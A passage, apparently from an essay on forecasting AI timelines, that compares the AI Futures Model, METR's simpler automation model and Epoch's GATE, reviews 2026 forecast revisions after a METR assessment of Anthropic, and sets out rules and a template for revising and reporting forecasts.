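- TED-AI comes next, followed by superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

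Some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its most important results is whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement once it has replaced human researchers. In the median case of the December 2025 version, each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last when only research taste was improving. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

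The forecast date for the first milestone depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model originally estimated this by extending METR's time horizons to a length that might be enough, but nobody knows what that length is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. With the original five-month doubling time but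 an uplift of 1.2 in August 2026, the date would be May 2029.

Revenue extrapolation is cruder. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated frontier companies' annual revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to a given ability. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring because they use different data.

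Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjust the model's results by judgement. In December, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution at both ends.

### Two simpler or broader models

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. Its two equations are:

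dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))<sup>α</sup> C<sup>ζ</sup> S<sup>1−β</sup>

f = σ(v(ln(CS) − ln E))

Here *S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute contribute, *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder, and *v* sets how quickly better AI takes over more tasks.

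People do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do half of the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining one, and if it can do 99%, they have a hundred times as much. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 3.2 times as fast when *α* is 0.25.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends most on *β* and *v*, and there is little evidence for the value of either. Going from 50% to 73% automation might take from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. METR could not test the model on past data because AI did little AI research before 2025.

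Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting effective compute automates work, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more investment. Building capacity faster costs more, so investment can't raise the supply of compute immediately. The model solves for the investment path that maximizes the value people get from consumption over time. Real companies and governments don't coordinate this way, so the results describe what an efficient economy might do.

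| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Dates for AI research milestones | Share of AI research that AI can do | Automation, investment and economic output |
| Path of compute | Assumed | Assumed | Depends on investment |
| Elasticity between research labour and compute | About 0.87 | 1 | Not a central part of the model |
| Left out | A separate role for data; automated chip design and production | Data; research taste as a separate skill; the wider economy | Data as an input; new kinds of work; growth unrelated to AI |
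| Median date | Varies with each author's settings | 2032, for 99% automation | 2034, for AGI |

None of the three models has a separate input for training data, so all of them may be too optimistic about work without quick feedback. Their published dates also don't account for a deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who uses these dates has to add the effects of data limits and any slowdown. The similar dates in the last row only weakly confirm each other, because METR built its model from AI Futures Project's, and GATE's date, as reported by AI Futures Project, is for a different target.

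A simpler model is easier to check and is usually enough for a forecast of a year or two. The large models are more useful for finding out which assumption a long-range forecast depends on.

### The forecasts before November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions with reasons, which show how a forecast changes in practice. In its first large revision, in December 2025, the group replaced its *AI 2027* model and moved its median date for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of the change came from correcting the model, not from new evidence. For example, the group had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find, and had treated labour as the only input to software progress.

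The dates then moved earlier twice. The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder.

| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for the April change. METR had improved its test, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That last change was a judgement, and because it is listed separately, a reader who disagrees can reverse it.

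The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

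Five days after METR's report, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

The AI Futures Model gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher when restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste as a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. A trend in how much of Anthropic's research had been automated by AI pointed to late 2027.

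The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it. An error in either would shift several of the dates together.

### Did the evidence justify so large a change?

The restricted model keeps only simulations that match METR's estimate, as if the estimate were exact. But METR's range for the overall speedup was 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, that range implies a speedup from AI of 1.24 to 2.6. A speedup of 1.24 would have been much less surprising in August.

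An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the evidence should change their estimate that the acceleration is real. They multiply their starting odds by how many times likelier the findings are if the acceleration is real than if it isn't. If they start at a 4% chance, or odds of 4 to 96, and the findings are 20 times likelier if the acceleration is real, the odds become 80 to 96, or about a 45% chance.

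The starting chance may also have been too low, because the 4% came from one model, which could be wrong. If there was a 20% chance that it was wrong, and a better model would have given the acceleration a 30% chance, the starting chance rises to about 9%.

| How much likelier the findings are if the acceleration is real | Starting from 4% | Starting from 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | 33% |
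| 20 times | 45% | 66% |

If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 80% with an acceleration that large and 20% without it, these results imply an overall chance of 30% to 60%. All of these inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a large revision was reasonable and that an outsider needs considerable trust in METR's judgement to go past even odds. People who saw the redacted evidence can justify a higher multiplier than people who saw only the conclusions.

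Cotra gives a reason for more trust. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company has already crossed it. A company has legal reasons not to mislead investors, though such filings also warn of many things that never happen.

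In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then became more doubtful. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If progress is really twice as fast, that leaves a factor of 1.6 for everything else, which is close to 1.7. If the true speedup is 1.4, it leaves only 1.13. The objection therefore matters more if METR has also overestimated the speedup.

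Tadepalli also doubts that Anthropic's researchers work many times faster than they would without AI. Because people duplicate one another's work, the calculation treats a team's speed as rising with the square root of its size. Making everyone seven times as fast is then worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its models. OpenAI's researchers would have given up only 40% of their team's headcount to keep the company's best agents, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked them to compare those agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also describes a different company.

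Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is Google's return to the frontier. If internal use of AI determined which company led, a developer with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence, because public releases reveal little about what each company uses internally.

Another weak point in the revision is that the median simulation behind the February 2027 date has AI's research taste matching an ordinary researcher's by September 2026. METR's November tests found no useful AI-designed evaluations. Designing evaluations is only one research skill, but it is an important one, so this result is a reason to prefer the later dates. The low success rates inside OpenAI and Google that Naam compared with benchmarks also support the later dates.

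The forecast for TED-AI has less support than the one for AI research because, as Tadepalli points out, METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data or feedback to master medicine or management, and the assessment gives people who expect that obstacle no reason to change their minds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that the revision was in the right direction but that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. This view fits the public evidence better than either the group's forecast or a return to its August dates. Mowshowitz adds that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration.

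### Rules for revising a forecast

Deciding what evidence would change a forecast is easiest before that evidence arrives. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less to later ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

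When the evidence does arrive, a few habits prevent most errors:

- Record changes in evidence, method and judgement separately. A corrected formula is no sign that AI has sped up or slowed down.
- Allow for errors in a new measurement. A report of 1.7 with a wide range should count for less than an exact 1.7.
- Find out whether several signs share a source. If three forecasters move after reading the same report, that is one piece of evidence.
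- Keep some probability for the chance that the model is wrong. If an outcome with a 4% chance occurs, examine the assumptions as well as the new data.
- Look for repeated errors in one direction. Todd found that over 18 months almost everyone except AI company leaders expected progress to be too slow, and that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18.

Small revisions can follow the same rules. In early 2026, Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which slightly more than doubled the odds. The forecast's author had personally tested some of the evidence for the change.

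### A template for reporting

A published forecast should let readers replace any assumption they reject. The example below uses an invented index, which starts at 100, from the simulation in which software and compute move together.

| Part | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The ability, the models that count and the date | Best public model on 31 December |
| Measure | The test, its version and the set-up | The index, version 1, on its standard harness |
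| Trend | The rate, the period and the starting point | 12 points a year, from a period with little AI help; now at 100 |
| Adjustments | Each factor, its size and how it combines with the others | Software adds 9 or 12 points and compute adds 4 or 6, both low or both high; 10% chance of an 8-point break |
| Conditions | What the forecast assumes about policy and other events | 30% chance of a two-month halt; no war or financial crisis |
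| Result | A median and an interval | 115, with a 90% interval of 111 to 121 |
| Observations that would change it | What to watch, when, and what to do | If a halt becomes certain, lower the mean gain from 15.5 to 13.7. If the gain by 30 June is under 4 points or over 9, no case without a break fits, so check the test and refit the trend |
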